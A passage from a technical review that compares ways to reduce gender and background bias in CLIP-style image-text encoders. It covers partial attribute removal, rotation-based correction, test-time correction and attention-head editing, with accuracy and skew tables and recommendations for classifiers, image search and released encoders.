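Partial removal can still reduce bias a lot, because similarity multiplies the image's component by the text's. If both components are 0.30 along one direction, gender contributes 0.09 to the similarity. Correcting both cuts that contribution by 85%, to 0.013, while correcting only one cuts it to 0.035. Lian and colleagues also measured the largest reduction on Flickr30K when they corrected both. Gender MaxSkew fell from 0.203 to 0.118, compared with 0.134 when they corrected only images and 0.133 when they corrected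 only text.

### What the guarantee is worth

If an image and a sentence both have an attribute component of 0.30, the limit that Lian and colleagues prove for the change in their similarity is

√(2 × 0.018) + √(2 × 0.018) ≈ 0.38

The classes in the duck example were only 0.02 apart, so a change within the limit could reverse almost any prediction. The limit is loose, because the largest possible change with one attribute direction is 2 × (0.30² − 0.116²), or about 0.15, but even that is more than seven times the difference between the classes.

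Lian and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee concerns geometry, not task scores, so the case for the method depends on its measured results. The retrieval results given earlier are the strongest. The benefit in classification is small. On CelebA, the average equal-opportunity gap fell from 25.1 points to 23.6, compared with 23.3 for RoboShot.

With the image generator Stable Diffusion, the method reduced gender imbalance on neutral prompts as much as full removal did. Across 34 occupations, the more common gender's average share of the pictures fell from about 84% to 78% with either method. On prompts that name a gender, accuracy barely changed, but an automatic score for how well the pictures matched the prompts dropped from 32.8 to 24.2, compared with 19.7 for Orth-Proj. The drop to 24.2 is hard to reconcile with the claim that the method preserves the model's usefulness.

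### Side effects on other attributes

Removing one attribute from an embedding can increase its bias on others. *Wring Out the Bias* (Gerych, Parent and colleagues, 2026) shows that full removal multiplies the bias along any unrelated direction by 1/√(1 − p²), where p is the embedding's component along the removed direction, because rescaling the embedding to unit length stretches what is left. The factor is 1.05 when p is 0.30 but 1.90 when p is 0.85. This is another reason to remove only the difference between groups. The stretching alone cannot reorder one query's results, since it multiplies all their similarities equally, but it can change a classification if the class sentences have different factors.

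WRING rotates the embedding instead of shortening it. Suppose a query has a component of 0.4 along what the male and female embeddings share and 0.3 along their difference. WRING changes these to 0.5 and 0, which preserves the embedding's length and its components in all unrelated directions.

There is little evidence that this matters in practice. In the main experiments, WRING changed untargeted biases less than projection did, but the measure uses absolute values, so a fall in bias counts the same as a rise. A test on hair colour in CelebA is easier to interpret. The methods targeted gender, and each column gives worst-group accuracy in percent for groups defined by a different attribute.

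| Method | Gender | Age | Skin tone | Nose shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified CLIP | 72.8 | 87.4 | 86.4 | 85.9 |
| FairerCLIP (trained) | 84.8 | 82.7 | 83.3 | 84.2 |
| Projection | 78.9 | 85.1 | 85.3 | 84.6 |
| WRING | 80.6 | 85.6 | 85.0 | 85.2 |

The trained method helped most with gender and did the most harm elsewhere. WRING and projection differ by less than two points in every column, which is little reason to prefer either.

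### Corrections applied at use

For each sensitive query, the method in *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* takes ten gradient steps on the text encoder, using a reward for both a good match and balance among the top 1,024 candidates, then restores the original weights. The paper describes the method as training-free, although it needs labelled faces.

On FairFace with ViT-B/16, the training-free correction lowered gender MaxSkew to 0.082, no better than the trained joint module, so its advantage is limited to harder collections such as FACET. It also processes only about two sensitive queries a second on one GPU, compared with more than 200 for unmodified CLIP.

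Yeo and colleagues correct the image encoder from the inside. In a vision transformer, the image embedding is a sum that includes a separate contribution from each attention head, a small unit that gathers information from different parts of the picture. Their method, Locate-Then-Correct, works as follows:

1. Collect images whose background contradicts the class, and separate those that CLIP gets right from those it gets wrong.
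2. Find the heads that matter more in the wrong predictions, which probably carry the background's influence, and those that matter more in the right ones.
3. Replace the output of the first kind with its average over the dataset.
4. Strengthen the output of the second kind along directions that a language model describes as real differences between the classes.

The next table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, with average accuracy in parentheses. It is the best available comparison of trained and training-free methods because all the methods use the same encoders.

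| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 49.7 (72.1) | 44.5 (72.3) | 50.3 (69.5) |
| Orth-Cali | 68.1 (73.3) | 73.3 (78.6) | 18.1 (41.9) |
| RoboShot | 57.5 (63.0) | 70.5 (79.0) | 60.7 (71.6) |
| Heads, true groups | 73.3 (74.6) | 74.6 (84.1) | 71.3 (74.9) |
| Heads, guessed groups | 61.8 (72.0) | 75.5 (84.0) | 73.7 (77.4) |
| Contrastive adapter | 83.2 (86.9) | 83.7 (89.3) | 87.5 (91.3) |
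| Retrained classifier and heads | 86.4 (91.2) | 89.6 (92.6) | 89.1 (92.8) |

Most of the gain from correcting heads comes from step 4. Without it, worst-group accuracy was 62.5%, 51.8% and 60.5% with the three encoders. The method is therefore less useful for open searches, which have no classes for step 4 to strengthen. On FairFace, step 3 alone lowered gender MaxSkew from 0.313 to 0.168 with ViT-B/16, but only from 0.301 to 0.262 with ViT-L/14. Yeo and colleagues had chosen the heads using the occupation pictures, so the ViT-B/16 result is an encouraging case of transfer.

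The correction needs no extra pass through the encoder and should add almost nothing to the running time. But it requires access to the encoder's internals, and a team would have to recompute any stored image embeddings.

### Whether another model would do

Switching to a larger version of the same model is a poor way to reduce bias. Sarridis and colleagues made 26 comparisons in which only the size of the image encoder changed. The larger model was more accurate on ImageNet in 25 of them, by 2.6 points on average. Worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 0.6 points on CelebA and 4.2 on UrbanCars, where results varied widely. Larger models may be better at using context. Model size correlated with accuracy at 0.52 when the background and the nearby object both fit the car, but at only 0.16 when both were misleading. For the amount of training data, the two correlations were almost equal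 (0.53 and 0.54).

Moving to a model with different training data looks much more promising. These are worst-group accuracies without any debiasing:

| Model | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 72.2% | 51.2% |
| SigLIP2, ViT-B/16 | 87.2% | 83.2% |
| DFN-5B, ViT-H/14 | 87.0% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP, SO400M | 89.2% | 86.4% |

SigLIP and SigLIP2 are CLIP-style models trained on about 10 billion image-text pairs, and DFN-5B is a heavily filtered dataset. The models in the first two rows have image encoders of the same type and size, but the newer model is 15 points better on CelebA and 32 points better on UrbanCars. These gains are as large as those of many debiasing methods. A team should probably expect smaller gains, because the last three models are among the best of 194 on these same test images.

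The study did not measure search results, and other evidence about them is mixed. In tests by Yeo and colleagues, unmodified ViT-H/14 had a much lower gender MaxSkew than ViT-B/16 on FairFace (0.133 against 0.313), but the two scored nearly the same on searches for occupations (0.283 against 0.299).

In all three cases below, the easiest first step is to take two or three models trained on well-curated data and test them on the team's own images. If one of them meets the target, it needs no correction.

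### A fixed classifier with labelled data

Training is the better choice here. In the Waterbirds comparison above, the contrastive adapter's worst-group accuracy was 8 to 14 points higher than that of the best training-free method, and its average accuracy was higher too. Training-free methods also look unreliable with many classes. On CounterAnimal, which shows animals in unusual surroundings and uses ImageNet's 1,000 classes, Orth-Cali and RoboShot both did worse than unmodified CLIP with all three encoders. Correcting heads improved accuracy by only 0.2 to 1.1 points.

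An ordinary adapter is still the first thing to try, followed by a rebalanced linear classifier or contrastive adapting if the worst group has low accuracy. If the team can also change the heads, it may be best to combine both kinds of method, which gave the highest scores in the table.

A test on a few hundred labelled images from the place where the classifier will run could reverse the choice of a trained module. If the module's advantage on the worst group disappears there, the training-free formula or the replacement model is preferable, because neither adds a trained part to maintain.

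### An open image search

For a search over varied photographs, Lian and colleagues' partial removal method is the best starting point. It matched the least biased trained or label-based methods on two photo collections and lost much less recall. It also suits unpredictable queries because it builds a new attribute direction for each one.

This flexibility requires a language model call for each new query, although a team can store the directions for common queries. The image correction also depends on the query, so the system has to compute each image's attribute component during the search instead of correcting its stored embeddings once. This adds roughly one dot product per image and direction. Queries that name a gender should skip the correction.

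The trained joint module could be a better choice than the training-free correction for a collection of cropped faces, where it worked best. Lian and colleagues did not include it in their retrieval comparison, so a team with such a collection would need to run both and compare MaxSkew and recall. The module did poorly on FACET, so it is a weaker candidate for other photographs.

If too much bias remains after partial removal, the per-query method is worth testing, provided the team has labelled faces and can accept half a second per search. A business that receives thousands of sensitive queries a minute would need many GPUs to run it.

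### A general encoder released to others

The developer of a general encoder does not know which queries, classes or attributes its users will care about, so the safest choice is to release an uncorrected model with good training data, publish its bias scores and offer the correction as an optional step. A correction built into the weights is hard for users to undo and may remove information they need. It may also harm other groups, as FairerCLIP did in the CelebA test above.

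The optional step would need one fixed direction or matrix, because the developer cannot run a language model on every future query. Chuang and colleagues provide some evidence that this can work. They built a single matrix from 80 professions and tested it on 20 others. For the new professions, the average distance between the male and female versions of a sentence fell from 0.54 to 0.16, almost as much as for the original ones. The effect on generated pictures of the new professions was smaller, with the more common gender's average share falling from about 79% to 75%.

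Task-independent trained modules, such as Jang and colleagues', are the main alternative, but their results on Waterbirds are still too weak to justify building one into a released model. A corrected encoder would become the better release if it reduced bias on at least two kinds of image, stayed within about a point of the original on retrieval and on new classes, still worked for queries that name a gender, and did not increase bias on untargeted attributes. None of the methods compared here has passed all these tests.
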